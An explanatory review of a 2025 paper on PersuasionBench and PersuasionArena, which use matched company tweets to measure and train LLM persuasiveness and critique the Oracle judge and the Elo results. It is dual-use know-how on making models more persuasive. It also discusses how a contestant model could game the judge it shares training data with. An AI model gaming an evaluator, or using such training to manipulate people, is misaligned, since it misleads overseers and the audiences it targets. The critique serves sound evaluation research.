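# PersuasionBench and PersuasionArena: measuring how persuasive language models are

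## What did the authors set out to measure, and with what data?

PersuasionBench and PersuasionArena are two linked tests of how persuasive large language models are. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) builds both from tweets in which companies and other organisations promote themselves. PersuasionBench is a collection of fixed tasks, such as picking which of two tweets got more likes. In PersuasionArena, models compete to rewrite the same weak tweet. A specially trained model, the Oracle, predicts which version would get more likes, and each model's wins and losses determine its rating.

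The four authors, Somesh Singh, Yaman K Singla, Harini SI and Balaji Krishnamurthy, work in Adobe's Media and Data Science Research group. They posted a first version under the same title in October 2024 (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) and published the revised one at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A few of the data counts differ between the two versions.

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and can then write text of its own. What it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The main model in the Adobe work has 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, here writing and judging tweets.

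### Earlier tests of persuasion

The usual way to find out whether a model is persuasive is to test it on people. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had participants rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rate the claim again. They measured persuasiveness by the change in rating. The 56 claims, two opposing ones on each of 28 topics, concerned matters on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. People wrote some of the arguments and five Claude models wrote the rest. As a control, participants also read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings.

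Durmus and colleagues needed 3,832 participants, even though only three people rated each argument and the study tested only one company's models. They also tried using models as raters, but the models' scores did not correlate well with the human scores. They suspected several reasons, including that models favour their own arguments and agree too readily with what they read.

Singh and colleagues still wanted an automatic test, so they took the human judgments from existing records of the likes that followers had given to real tweets. They object that surveys are expensive, so each covers few topics and models, and that surveys ignore the effects of speaker, audience, time and channel. The complaint about cost seems stronger, because a survey in which everyone reads an unsigned argument on a screen does hold speaker and channel fixed, if only by removing them.

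They call their work the first large-scale automated benchmark of its kind. That claim depends partly on the word "large-scale", because Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, had posted a benchmark of persuasive writing in June 2024, four months before the Adobe preprint.

### Transsuasion

A formula in communication research that goes back to Harold Lasswell divides communication into who says what to whom, through which channel, when and with what effect. Singh and colleagues coined the word "transsuasion" for rewriting the "what" to get a stronger response while the sender, audience, time and channel stay the same. The response could be clicks, views or spending, but in the tweet data it is likes.

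They compare the task with two familiar ones. Translation carries a text from one language to another and keeps the meaning; style transfer turns, say, formal prose into casual prose and keeps the meaning too. In transsuasion the meaning should again survive, but the thing that has to change isn't in the text at all. It is what readers do. A bilingual reader can look at a translation and see whether it is right, whereas nobody can tell from a rewritten tweet alone how many likes it would have received. The task also normally runs in one direction, since few people want a less persuasive version of their message. (The exception is work on helping people resist persuasion.)

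Singh and colleagues cite a field experiment to show that wording can matter this much. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a university copying machine. When the experimenter gave no reason, 60% agreed. Agreement rose to 94% when the experimenter added "because I'm in a rush". It was almost as high, at 93%, with "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason.

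The photocopier study is a shakier example than its fame suggests. The percentages represent 9 people out of 15, 14 out of 15 and 15 out of 16, and they apply only to small favours, where the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the person asking. For big favours the rates were 24%, 24% and 42%, so the empty reason made no difference. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, pools the two kinds of favour and finds that the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. It also cites a partial replication by Folkes in 1985, with somewhat different wording, that did not reproduce the result. But the benchmark assumes only that wording sometimes changes a response, and there is better evidence for that on Twitter itself.

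### The matched-tweet method

That evidence and the method both come from Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), *The effect of wording on message propagation*. They noticed that the same person often tweets the same link twice in different words. This is a natural experiment, in which one factor happens to vary, without anyone designing it to, while others stay roughly fixed. Here the wording varies, the author and topic stay the same, and retweet counts measure how far each version spread. Twitter then showed tweets in strict chronological order, so no ranking algorithm affected which tweets readers saw.

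To isolate the effect of wording, Tan and colleagues used 632,000 pairs of tweets in which an account had posted the same text twice. Any gap in retweets within these pairs must come from something other than wording, so they looked for conditions under which the gap nearly vanished. They found that it did when the second tweet came within 12 hours of the first and the account had more than 5,000 followers. They then applied those limits to 1.77 million differently worded pairs and kept only those with clear differences in both text and retweets, which left 11,404 pairs.

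When 106 people tried to pick the more retweeted of two versions of a tweet, they were right 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that Tan and colleagues trained reached 65.6% on new pairs. Wording therefore helps predict which version gets more retweets, but only weakly.

Singh and colleagues accepted a looser design than Tan and colleagues used in order to get well over a hundred times as many pairs. They count likes instead of retweets, match most pairs by similar meaning instead of the same link, and allow 45 days between tweets instead of 12 hours.

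### From 168 million tweets to 3.9 million

The collection started with 10,135 Twitter usernames listed as "business" or "enterprise" in Wikipedia's knowledge graph. Google searches added related accounts, such as Adobe Photoshop's in addition to Adobe's, and Starbucks' many national accounts. Companies suit the purpose because their products change slowly while their marketers keep trying new ways to describe them.

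These accounts had posted 168 million tweets between 2007 and January 2023, when access through Twitter's programming interface ended. (Singh and colleagues gave 180 million in the 2024 version, and that number survives in one passage of the conference paper.) Four filters then worked on the tweets:

- Removing replies, which begin with "@" and attract little engagement, left 79 million.
- Removing everything from before 2015, to keep the language current, left 46 million.
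- Removing tweets of fewer than five words left 22.2 million.
- Removing tweets with fewer than four likes left 13.2 million.

Because of the last filter, the data excludes tweets that almost nobody liked, so even the weaker tweet in each pair had some success.

Singh and colleagues next dropped accounts with fewer than 100 tweets in total or more than 10 a day, which suggested automated or irregular posting. They also dropped accounts where more than a fifth of the tweets shared news links, because likes for news depend heavily on when it appears. That left 8.9 million tweets. They then used a language model, LLaMA-3-70B, to sort the remaining accounts into categories such as companies, organisations and persons, which cut the set to 2,357 accounts. They checked these by hand, which left 2,245 accounts with 3.9 million tweets.

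### How two tweets become a pair

The two tweets in a pair come from the same account and were posted at most 45 days apart. T1 is the less-liked tweet and T2 the more-liked one. The minimum gap in likes is 40 on a percentile scale according to the main table, though an appendix mentions 20.

To compare the meaning of two tweets, a program converts each into a long list of numbers, with similar tweets getting similar lists, and computes how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Some types of pair must score above 0.8, while others need only 0.6 but must also pass a test of "edit similarity", which is meant to ensure that some of the original words carry over. This second rule is unclear, because the 2024 version labels the same column "edit distance", which increases as texts become less similar, and the three examples printed for one type score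 0.45, 0.45 and 0.21 against a stated minimum of 0.6.

The dataset excludes pairs that differ by fewer than five characters, and no tweet may appear in more than 20 pairs. The text of the conference paper gives a total of 1.579 million pairs, but the types in its table add up to about 1.551 million. The difference comes from the type in which only the picture changes. Its count fell from 68,000 to 40,000 between versions of the paper, when a minimum for text similarity was added to the table, but the total in the text did not change.

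For example, one pair in the data consists of two posts by Dell Tech India advertising the same equipment for remote work, published at 11:30 on 11 and 12 December 2020. The first offered employers "purpose-built solutions" that would raise productivity, and got 8 likes. The second opened with "Protect your employees working from home as if they were in the office" and stressed security and trusted devices. It got 362 likes, about 45 times as many.

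The appeal to safety is only one possible reason the second tweet did better. Both tweets came from the same account at the same hour of day and promoted the same product in the same campaign. But the first, as printed, also misspells the campaign's hashtag, and something outside the text, such as paid promotion, could have helped the second. A model trained on many such pairs might well learn that appeals to safety work.

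### What the model may change

The pairs fall into eight types, according to how much freedom the rewriting model has.

| Type | What the model receives | What it produces | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Text without a picture | New text with close meaning | 265,000 |
| Paraphrase | Text without a picture | New text that keeps some of the words | 163,000 |
| Add image | Text without a picture | New text and a picture | 48,000 |
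| Free-form refine | Text, perhaps a picture | New text with close meaning, perhaps a picture | 701,000 |
| Free-form paraphrase | Text, perhaps a picture | New text that keeps some of the words, perhaps a picture | 24,000 |
| Visual only | Old text and picture, new text | New picture | 40,000 |
| Text only | Old text, old and new pictures | New text | 69,000 |
| Highlight | Text, perhaps a picture, and an extract from the linked web page | New text, perhaps a picture, stressing another aspect | 241,000 |

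The models handle pictures only as text. Another program describes each image in words, and the rewriting model outputs a description of the image to use.

In a text-only pair from Airbnb, one tweet says that travellers can "soon" stay with local hosts in Cuba, while the other opens with "Starting today" and asks readers to tag a friend. The similarity score is 0.88, although the news had changed between the two tweets. In a visual-only pair from Greenpeace, both tweets call for protecting the penguins' home, but one picture shows a group of penguins on rocks and the other shows a group in snow. The highlight type allows the most variation, because the model may use a different fact from the linked page. In a Greenpeace pair of this type, based on a single article, one tweet reads "What if wind turbines looked like trees?" and the other explains that new turbines for cities do look like trees.

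A ninth set, not included in the total of about 1.57 million, covers transcreation, which means adapting a message for a different audience. Since an ordinary tweet reaches the account's followers, Singh and colleagues used the account as a proxy for the audience. They matched similar tweets from different accounts of the same brand, such as Samsung's in India, Kenya and Canada. They grouped accounts by shared keywords, links, hashtags and mentions, with help from GPT-4, and kept those that address different countries. This gave 135,000 pairs. In one pair, Greenpeace USA celebrates the growth of solar and wind power, and five days later Greenpeace India calls for an end to coal.

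### Release

Because a dataset that teaches models to persuade can obviously be misused, Singh and colleagues planned to release their work in stages. They would publish the benchmark and the arena first, then the data in batches of 20%, initially only for use inside a controlled environment, while they monitored how persuasive the models submitted to the arena became. Their policy bans spam, fraud, coordinated fake accounts, passing off a model's text as human writing, political campaigning and lobbying. The list follows Anthropic's own rules for Claude almost item by item. The authors promise to monitor and enforce the policy to the best of their abilities, but it is less clear how anyone would enforce it once copies of the data circulate.

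The project site, *Measuring and Improving Persuasive Abilities of Generative Models* (2024), presents the types of transsuasion and has a sign-up form for people willing to judge texts. It doesn't give the number of batches released. The leaderboard, *Persuasion Arena* (2024), has columns for a model's name, training and average Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses), and a menu for viewing a single task.

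## How are models scored, and what did the scores show about size and training?

The matched pairs allow two kinds of test. In a simulative task, a model predicts how people will respond to a message. In a generative task, it writes or rewrites a message to get a stronger response. Singh and colleagues use two main tasks of each kind.

### The four main tasks

In the simplest task, the model gets a tweet, the account and the date, and predicts whether the tweet's number of likes was "low" (the bottom 30% for the month), "medium" or "high" (the top 20%). In the paper's example, Toyota Center, a venue in Houston, tweets that it is "starting the night off" with someone whose username the researchers masked, and the picture shows a man in a black hat singing into a microphone.

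The second task is to pick the better tweet in a pair. In a pair from Best Buy Canada, one tweet announces a one-day laptop sale with up to $250 off and the other promises "HOT DEALS" for Canada Day. The model is given every pair twice, once in each order, since language models tend to favour an option because of its position.

In the third task, the model writes a tweet that should get a given number of likes, working from keywords, a description of a picture or a summary of a web page. One example asks for a tweet from Apple's support account for 25 December 2021, using the words "iPhone", "iOS", "update" and "support". But the prompt that Singh and colleagues print for this task asks for as much engagement as possible and gives no number of likes, so some models may have been asked only for a popular tweet.

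In the last task, transsuasion itself, the model receives T1, the account and the date, and has to write a version that will get more likes. For example, *National Geographic* had asked its followers whether they were "looking to escape the chill", with a link to a list of places to visit. The fine-tuned model's version begins "Feeling the chill of the season?" and invites them to "warm up" with the list. Some rewrites change the content as well as the wording. Microsoft's account for business partners had advised readers to use search rankings and web traffic trends in their marketing, and the model turned this into advice to "create compelling content".

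All four tasks belong to PersuasionBench. PersuasionArena includes only rewriting from these and adds transcreation, a task about blog traffic, and judgments by human users. The division isn't strict, since Singh and colleagues also had the Oracle rate the tweets from the third task.

For the benchmark, Singh and colleagues score a rewrite by how closely its wording matches T2, which rewards imitation. On one such measure, the overlap of single words, the fine-tuned model scored 46 and GPT-4 scored 37 when refining a text. But a rewrite could share hardly any words with T2 and still do better with readers. Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and use the arena to address it.

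### How the Oracle judges a contest

The arena's judge, called the Oracle, is a version of Vicuna-1.5-13B, an open model derived from Meta's LLaMA. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned it with the best training method they had found. They wanted a judge working under ideal conditions, so they included the tweets held back from their other models, and the Oracle was therefore trained on how T1 and T2 performed. This does not by itself make its verdicts trustworthy.

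T1 and T2 take part as players too, with their original wording. T1 is the baseline, and a model with a lower rating than T1 has, in the Oracle's judgment, tended to make tweets worse. T2 is the topline. (In an appendix, Singh and colleagues define the topline differently, by the 75th percentile of a brand's tweets over two months, but in the table of ratings it means T2.)

Elo ratings come from chess, and only the gap between two of them has a meaning. It gives the expected chance that the higher-rated player wins:

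expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

T2 has an average rating of 1357 and GPT-4o has 1251, a gap of 106. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.265, and 10 to the power of −0.265 is about 0.54. T2's expected win rate against GPT-4o is therefore 1/(1 + 0.54), or about 65%.

In their abstract, however, Singh and colleagues mistakenly write that GPT-4o "loses only 36% times when playing against the best human persuader". In the body of the paper, they give the human side a 64% chance of winning, which fits their table, so 36% must be GPT-4o's share of wins.

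The "best human persuader" is the tweet T2, not a marketer competing with GPT-4o. T2 is harder to beat than a typical marketer's tweet because Singh and colleagues used like counts to choose it.

A rating also depends on which other models are competing, so a rating of 1251 in this arena can't be compared with a rating from another one. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of persuasion and left out tournaments for this reason. Singh and colleagues give no margins of error for their ratings, so it is hard to know how large a gap between two ratings has to be to be meaningful.

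### What the models could predict

The table gives the main results. The off-the-shelf models' prediction scores were measured with five or ten solved examples in the prompt, which usually raised the scores. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table does not show how current models perform.

| Player | Like level, % right (chance 33.3) | Better tweet, % right (chance 50) | Average Elo rating |
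|---|---|---|---|
| T2, the more-liked tweet | – | – | 1357 |
| Fine-tuned 13B model | 61.3 | 80.9 | 1293 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 62.1 | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 40.3 | 56.2 | 1213 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 38.5 | 54.3 | 1187 |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 56.1 | 74.1 | 1099 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 51.5 | 1092 |
| T1, the less-liked tweet | – | – | 979 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.8 | 50.1 | 877 |

GPT-4o picked the better tweet 57% of the time without examples and 62% with ten. The other models were closer to chance. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) reports a similar result for arguments. LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 53% of the time when choosing between paraphrases of a successful and an unsuccessful argument.

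Without examples, Vicuna was right 40% of the time and GPT-3.5 44%, both worse than the 50% expected by chance. The test had about 9,000 pairs, so these scores are too low to be bad luck. Always giving the same letter wouldn't explain them either, because each pair appears in both orders and a model that did so would score exactly 50%. Either the models tended to pick the weaker tweet, or Singh and colleagues counted unusable or inconsistent answers as wrong. The second seems more likely, since five examples raised both models to about 50%.

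The "medium" group for like levels covers half of the percentile range. If the test tweets fall into the three groups in those proportions, a program that always answered "medium" would be right 50% of the time, which would be a better baseline for the like-level scores than the 33% in the table. Every off-the-shelf model scored below 50%, but the fine-tuned 13B model scored 61%.

Fine-tuning made a large difference to both predictions. The 13B model picked the better tweet 81% of the time, close to the Oracle's 82%. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 77% for accounts missing from its training data and to 78% for tweets from a later period.

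Singh and colleagues included prediction because they expected a persuasive writer to be able to judge its own drafts. Their results don't support this very well. The fine-tuned 7B model was much better than GPT-4o at telling which tweet would win, but much worse at writing one. LLaMA-3-70B could barely tell the two tweets apart, yet its rewrites should beat T1 about three times out of four.

### What the models could write

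By the Elo formula, the fine-tuned 13B model should beat GPT-4o in 56% of contests. Vicuna, the model it was fine-tuned from, rated about 100 points lower than T1, the original weak tweet, so the Oracle would pick T1 over Vicuna's attempt to improve it about 64% of the time.

The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o varied with the subject. It won close to 80% of contests on new retail products, online sales and new food and drink items, but GPT-4o did as well or slightly better on market analysis, the growth of social media platforms and technology in fashion. GPT-4o was also clearly better at transcreation, with a rating of 1241 against 1136.

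On average, the human topline, T2, rated higher than every model. Singh and colleagues suggest that training can take a model beyond it, and point to two tasks where their best model came out ahead, though only by a little. It scored 1320 against 1318 when the tweet could stress another aspect of a web page, and 1290 against 1276 when the model wrote from a picture. A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. The fine-tuned model's wins over the topline tended to be for brands with fewer followers, whose own tweets may have been easier to improve on.

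The researchers also fed a model's rewrite back to it for further rounds and report that this increases persuasiveness up to about the third round, but the ratings are mixed. The fine-tuned 13B model rose from 1293 to 1304 after three rounds, but a variant of it fell from 1299 to 1287, and GPT-4 fell from 1213 to 1191 after two rounds. A separate test counted how many successive improvements a model could make to the same tweet, with a few failures allowed. GPT-4 made about one and the fine-tuned model about four.

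The arena always starts from a weak tweet. When Singh and colleagues gave the models tweets of all popularity levels, GPT-4 improved the unpopular ones and made the popular ones worse. With five examples in the prompt, it scored +47 on tweets with few likes, +28 on the middle group and −20 on popular tweets. These scores seem to be the share of tweets that got better minus the share that got worse, as judged by the Oracle. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The fine-tuned 13B model scored +79, +74 and +12 on the same groups.

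Any writer would probably make the most popular tweets somewhat less persuasive by rewriting them. Those tweets became popular partly because their wording happened to work unusually well, and most changes will lose some of that. Singh and colleagues write that their models had gains at every level, but their 7B model scored −11 on popular tweets.

### What each training recipe added

Singh and colleagues started from Vicuna-1.5-13B and some 3 million tweets, and compared four recipes.

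The first training recipe used only two tasks, predicting likes and writing tweets to specification. It raised the model's rating from 877 to 1195, slightly higher than LLaMA-3-70B. The model also learned to pick the better of two tweets 78% of the time, although it had trained only on single tweets. So the like counts of individual tweets contained most of the information the model needed to compare them.

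The second recipe added the matched pairs. Accuracy at picking the better tweet rose by only three points, to 81%, but the rating for writing rose by 98, to 1293. Under the rating formula, a model with this training should beat one without it 64% of the time. Training on the pairs therefore seems to have improved rewriting much more than judgment.

The third recipe added the model's own explanations. Singh and colleagues gave Vicuna a T1 and its T2 and asked for two or three broad suggestions for turning one into the other, such as a friendlier tone or a clearer call to action. They attached these suggestions to 30,000 training examples and left them out during testing. The rating barely changed, from 1293 to 1299, and accuracy at picking the better tweet fell from 81% to 79%. The explanations helped more with popular tweets, where the score rose from +12 to +32, and with tasks outside the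 tweet data, where the gains were 3% to 6%.

The fourth recipe was direct preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse version together and trains it to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the good example, which the model learns to reproduce. The model trained with preference optimisation was rated 1283, ten points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on all the tasks, but its rewrites stayed slightly closer to the originals. They kept 95% of names of people, places and products, compared with 92%, and matched the original facts in 94.3% of cases, compared with 93.6%.

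Apart from the first two steps, the recipes score nearly the same on tweets. Singh and colleagues write that the version with explanations "performs the best", but the highest rating they report is for the version without explanations, after three rounds of rewriting. The difference is five points.

### Does a larger model persuade better?

Singh and colleagues find that persuasiveness rises with model size, and that fine-tuning lets a small model overtake models 13 to 100 times as large, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But OpenAI has not disclosed how large those models are. Singh and colleagues put an asterisk in the size column of their results for all the OpenAI models. They also describe LLaMA-3-70B as much smaller than GPT-3.5, without giving a figure.

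Of the two off-the-shelf models of known size, LLaMA-3 (70 billion parameters) rated 310 points higher than Vicuna (13 billion). LLaMA-3 is also a newer model with different training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from size. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. There, models try to persuade a fixed LLaMA model, and the "larger" models with the highest gains include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose makers have not published their sizes.

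Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B and a 13B model on the same tasks, which allows the cleanest comparison of size. The 7B model rated 1099 and the 13B model 1293, so the larger one should win about 75% of contests. The 13B model was also better at prediction, and the gap grew on unfamiliar material. For tweets from a later period, it picked the better one 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the 7B model. This is decent evidence that size helps when training stays the same, but it is a single comparison between two small models and can't show whether the benefit continues at 70 billion parameters or beyond.

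The evidence that training can outweigh size is also reasonable, provided it rests on the comparison with LLaMA-3-70B. The fine-tuned 13B model should beat that model 65% of the time with less than a fifth of the parameters. However, it was trained on millions of tweets of the kind used in the test, while LLaMA-3-70B was given three examples. Singh and colleagues did not fine-tune LLaMA-3-70B on the same data. If they had, the larger model might well have won again.

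Singh and colleagues offer one more case, the 7B model's win over GPT-3.5, with an average rating of 1099 to 1092. A seven-point lead gives an expected win rate of only 51%. Even the order is doubtful, because the "average" rating isn't the plain average of the twelve task ratings in the same table. Vicuna's average of 877, for example, is lower than all twelve of its task ratings. They don't explain how they calculated the average. The plain average puts GPT-3.5 ahead, by 1084 to 1067.

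The Oracle's two measures of rewriting also rank the fine-tuned 7B model and GPT-4 differently. GPT-4 rated 114 points higher in the arena, but the 7B model improved more tweets in the test on tweets of all levels, with an average score of +33 against GPT-4's +18. The results could both be right, since one test compares a rewrite with another model's rewrite and the other compares it with the original tweet. The data therefore don't give a single answer to which model writes better tweets.

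Newer tests suggest that size matters most at the bottom of the range. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine tests on fifteen models, from LLaMA-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most of the tests. In the rewriting test, adapted from the benchmark by Pauli and colleagues, a model's rank correlated at 0.58 with its general capability, measured by two standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Among the five most advanced models, though, the average correlation between rankings on the different persuasion tests was zero, partly because some of the strongest models refuse manipulative tasks and a refusal counts as a failure to persuade.

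## Do the scores measure persuasion?

A high rating in the arena means the Oracle predicts that a model's tweets will get many likes. That measures persuasion only if likes are a sign of persuasion and the Oracle accurately predicts what real readers would like. Singh and colleagues answer several objections on both points in a question-and-answer appendix to the conference paper.

### Likes and persuasion

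A like takes one tap and doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind or bought anything. Many people who see an organisation's tweets already follow it. When a Greenpeace follower likes a tweet about protecting penguins, the tweet probably hasn't persuaded them of anything new. A tweet about a laptop discount could also sell a lot of laptops but get very few likes.

*Resources for Persuasion Research*, an undated chapter on the website of co-author Yaman K Singla, calls retweets "a noisy proxy for persuasiveness" because content spreads for reasons unrelated to belief. The same seems true of likes. Swayable, a company that sells tests of how ads change opinions, surveyed 10,000 people about video ads and found no correlation between how much an ad changed opinions and how much engagement it got. Swayable has a commercial interest in this result, and videos may differ from tweets.

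Singh and colleagues accept that they train their models to predict engagement. They still call the work persuasion because, they say, the skill carries over to four other tasks. Their justification therefore depends on the quality of those four tests.

### What else differs within a pair

The dataset treats paired tweets as weaker and stronger versions of one message, but the two tweets can be about different things. On 10 August 2018, Greenpeace New Zealand celebrated a win for the oceans with a hashtag about banning plastic bags, and got 14 likes. On 28 August it celebrated another win for the oceans with a warning about seabed mining, and got 356. Followers may have cared more about the second piece of news. In another pair, AMD's Radeon Pro account got 9 likes for a tweet about the Radeon Pro Duo graphics card and, six weeks later, 304 for one about a different product, the Radeon Vega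 Frontier Edition.

Singh and colleagues print both pairs as examples of their data. They answer this kind of objection by saying that companies' products change slowly and that the dataset's matching rules keep the two tweets close in time and meaning. They also used GPT-4o to check whether the tweets in 2,000 pairs were factually consistent, counting only high-confidence verdicts. 88.3% of the pairs passed, so about one in eight failed. The test may also be too easy, because GPT-4o could have rated a tweet about plastic bags and a tweet about seabed mining as consistent just because they don't contradict each other.

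The researchers checked the time of posting more thoroughly, by trying to predict each account's likes from the hour and the day of the week. Hour and day explained 11% of the variance in the unfiltered tweets and only 1.3% in the final dataset. This is good evidence that the difference in likes within pairs isn't mostly due to when the tweets were posted. But Singh and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the content is the main driver of engagement. That doesn't follow, because the other 98.7% of the variance includes the effects of everything else, such as a product launch or a retweet by someone famous.

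It also includes advertising. Companies can pay Twitter to show a tweet to more people, and a promoted tweet will usually collect more likes regardless of its wording. The paper never mentions paid promotion, and none of its filters would remove promoted tweets. In one pair, a seller of house plans twice advertised similar tips for cleaning toilets. The first tweet got 5 likes and the second got 481. The second is not obviously better written (it misspells "maintenance"), and it's hard to believe that wording alone made it almost a hundred times as popular.

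Tan and colleagues measured this kind of noise using pairs of identical tweets, but Singh and colleagues report no such comparison. Their rule that the two tweets in a pair must differ widely in likes probably makes the noise worse, because it favours pairs in which something unusual happened to one tweet.

The text must still matter to some degree, because the fine-tuned model picks the tweet with more likes 81% of the time, which it couldn't do if likes were pure luck. But the model could be using the topic instead of the wording, for instance by learning that followers prefer new products to old ones. It could also be using the dates, which the prompt includes. In all seven of the paper's example pairs, the later tweet got more likes, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the order were random. Singh and colleagues don't report how often the later tweet wins in the whole dataset.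 The order probably explains only a little of the 81%, though, because a model trained on single tweets instead of pairs reached 78%.

### The Oracle's tastes

The Oracle and the fine-tuned 13B model that competes in the arena share a base model, a training method and most of their training tweets. The competing model could therefore learn to get high scores from the Oracle without learning to persuade people.

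Suppose companies tend to pay to promote tweets that contain "don't miss out". Those tweets get more likes because more people see them, and both models learn to associate the phrase with success. The contestant then adds the phrase to its rewrites, and the Oracle ranks those rewrites higher. The contestant's rating rises even if the phrase has no effect on readers.

Singh and colleagues print six rewrites that beat the human topline. All six are longer than the human tweet and contain exclamation marks, four have emojis, and three have some version of "don't miss". Where Nike had written "Leave them searching for somewhere to hide", the model wrote "Unleash your game with lightning speed!" Some readers may prefer the model's version, but only the Oracle has compared the two. Singh and colleagues found that hashtags, emojis and positive or negative sentiment couldn't explain the difference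 between weaker and stronger tweets. So the Oracle's scores probably don't depend only on emojis, but they could depend on less obvious features.

The Oracle also picks the wrong tweet in about 18% of real pairs, which should be fairly easy to judge because the two tweets are far apart in likes. Two competent rewrites of the same tweet are likely to be closer in quality, so I expect its error rate in the arena to be higher.

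Training the Oracle on the test tweets appears to have added little to its accuracy, because the fine-tuned contestant, which was not trained on those tweets, was right almost as often. Any bias from the overlap may favor the human topline, since the Oracle's training data included T2's wins but none of the rewrites.

Singh and colleagues defend the Oracle on the grounds that its rankings agree with human evaluations and word-overlap scores. The word-overlap scores compare each rewrite with T2, so they rely on the same tweets and can't reveal a bias in those tweets. The human evaluations are again the transfer tests.

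Shared training can't explain all the ratings. GPT-4o came close to the top without training on this dataset, and the fine-tuned 7B model was rated below GPT-4 despite training on it. But the fine-tuned 13B model leads GPT-4o by only 42 points, and a lead that small could easily come from preferences the model shares with the judge.

### The transfer tests

In each of the four transfer tests, a model predicts something about a text that already exists, and no audience sees the rewritten tweets. The tests could support the claim that a model understands how people respond, but they provide little evidence about whether its own writing persuades anyone, because a model can predict well and still write in a mediocre way, as the fine-tuned 7B model does.

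The table gives the main results. For the caption, blog and account tasks, the prompt included solved examples. The fine-tuned model is the version trained with explanations, though Singh and colleagues don't specify which version they used on the opinion data.

| Task | Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuned 13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on captions, % right | 49 | 63 | 61 | 65 | 50 |
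| Opinion after an argument, rank correlation | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Blog views, % right | 49.7 | 68.8 | 64.7 | – | about 50 |
| Blog dwell time, % right | 38.9 | 50.9 | 47.2 | – | about 50 |
| Which account posted a tweet, % right | 27 | 54 | 58 | 59 | 10 |

The caption votes come from a large company's app, released to more than 20,000 users. A user typed an idea for a social media post, received a caption written by a model, and could vote it up or down. The votes therefore came from people who wanted to post the caption rather than from its intended readers. Those who voted a caption up could choose a reason, such as "High quality" or "Production ready", but none of the listed reasons concerns persuasion. Singh and colleagues don't report the share of positive votes. If most votes were positive, always guessing "upvoted" would be right more than half the time.

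The opinion data from Anthropic is the most relevant of the four, because it records people's views before and after they read an argument. The model receives the claim, the argument and the person's first rating, and predicts the second rating. Many people change their rating little or not at all after one short argument, so a program that repeated the first rating might do very well, perhaps better than GPT-4o's 0.51. Singh and colleagues don't report this baseline, and the scores are hard to interpret without it. Predicting the change in rating would have been a better test.

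For the blog task, the researchers took 2,187 posts from a company's marketing blog and sorted them by number of views and by dwell time, the average time visitors spent on the page. They used the same low, medium and high groups as for tweets, so always answering "medium" would again be right about 50% of the time if the test posts keep those proportions. In that case, the fine-tuned model's 50.9% on dwell time is barely better than always answering "medium", but its 68.8% on views is much better. The printed prompts contain only the title, author, date and tags, plus the estimated reading time for the dwell-time task. They don't include the post itself, so the model's predictions can't be based on how persuasive the post is.

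In the last task, the model must identify which of ten accounts posted a tweet, when all ten belong to the same brand but address different audiences. This mainly tests whether the model can recognise the source.

Singh and colleagues report that the arena's ranking of models agrees strongly with the rankings on these tasks. The Kendall's tau is 0.69, which means that two rankings put about 85% of the pairs of models in the same order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B are more capable than Vicuna at most things, and a test of arithmetic might well produce a similar ranking. The rankings also disagree about the fine-tuned model, which beats GPT-4o in the arena but trails it slightly on captions with five examples, on the opinion data and on identifying accounts.

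Fine-tuning on tweets seems to have taught Vicuna something useful outside Twitter, since its scores rose on every task. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format, as Vicuna's scores on several tasks had been no better than a simple guess.

Singh and colleagues also compare their results with an OpenAI test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4o's arena rating gives it a 71% chance of beating GPT-3.5, which they describe as in line with its 78.1% on OpenAI's test. But OpenAI's percentage appears to be the chance that a model's reply is more persuasive than a human's. If so, the two numbers measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. The result clearly depends on the opponent, since OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's texts were not more persuasive overall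 than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three of twelve cases.

### Can marketers predict success?

Singh and colleagues argue that even experts can't tell what will persuade other people, which would make human judgment a poor standard for the models. Their evidence is more than 1,000 ads that a large company ran over about a year, with a total budget of over $10 million. They treat each ad's budget as a sign of the marketers' confidence in it, and report no significant correlation between budget and results.

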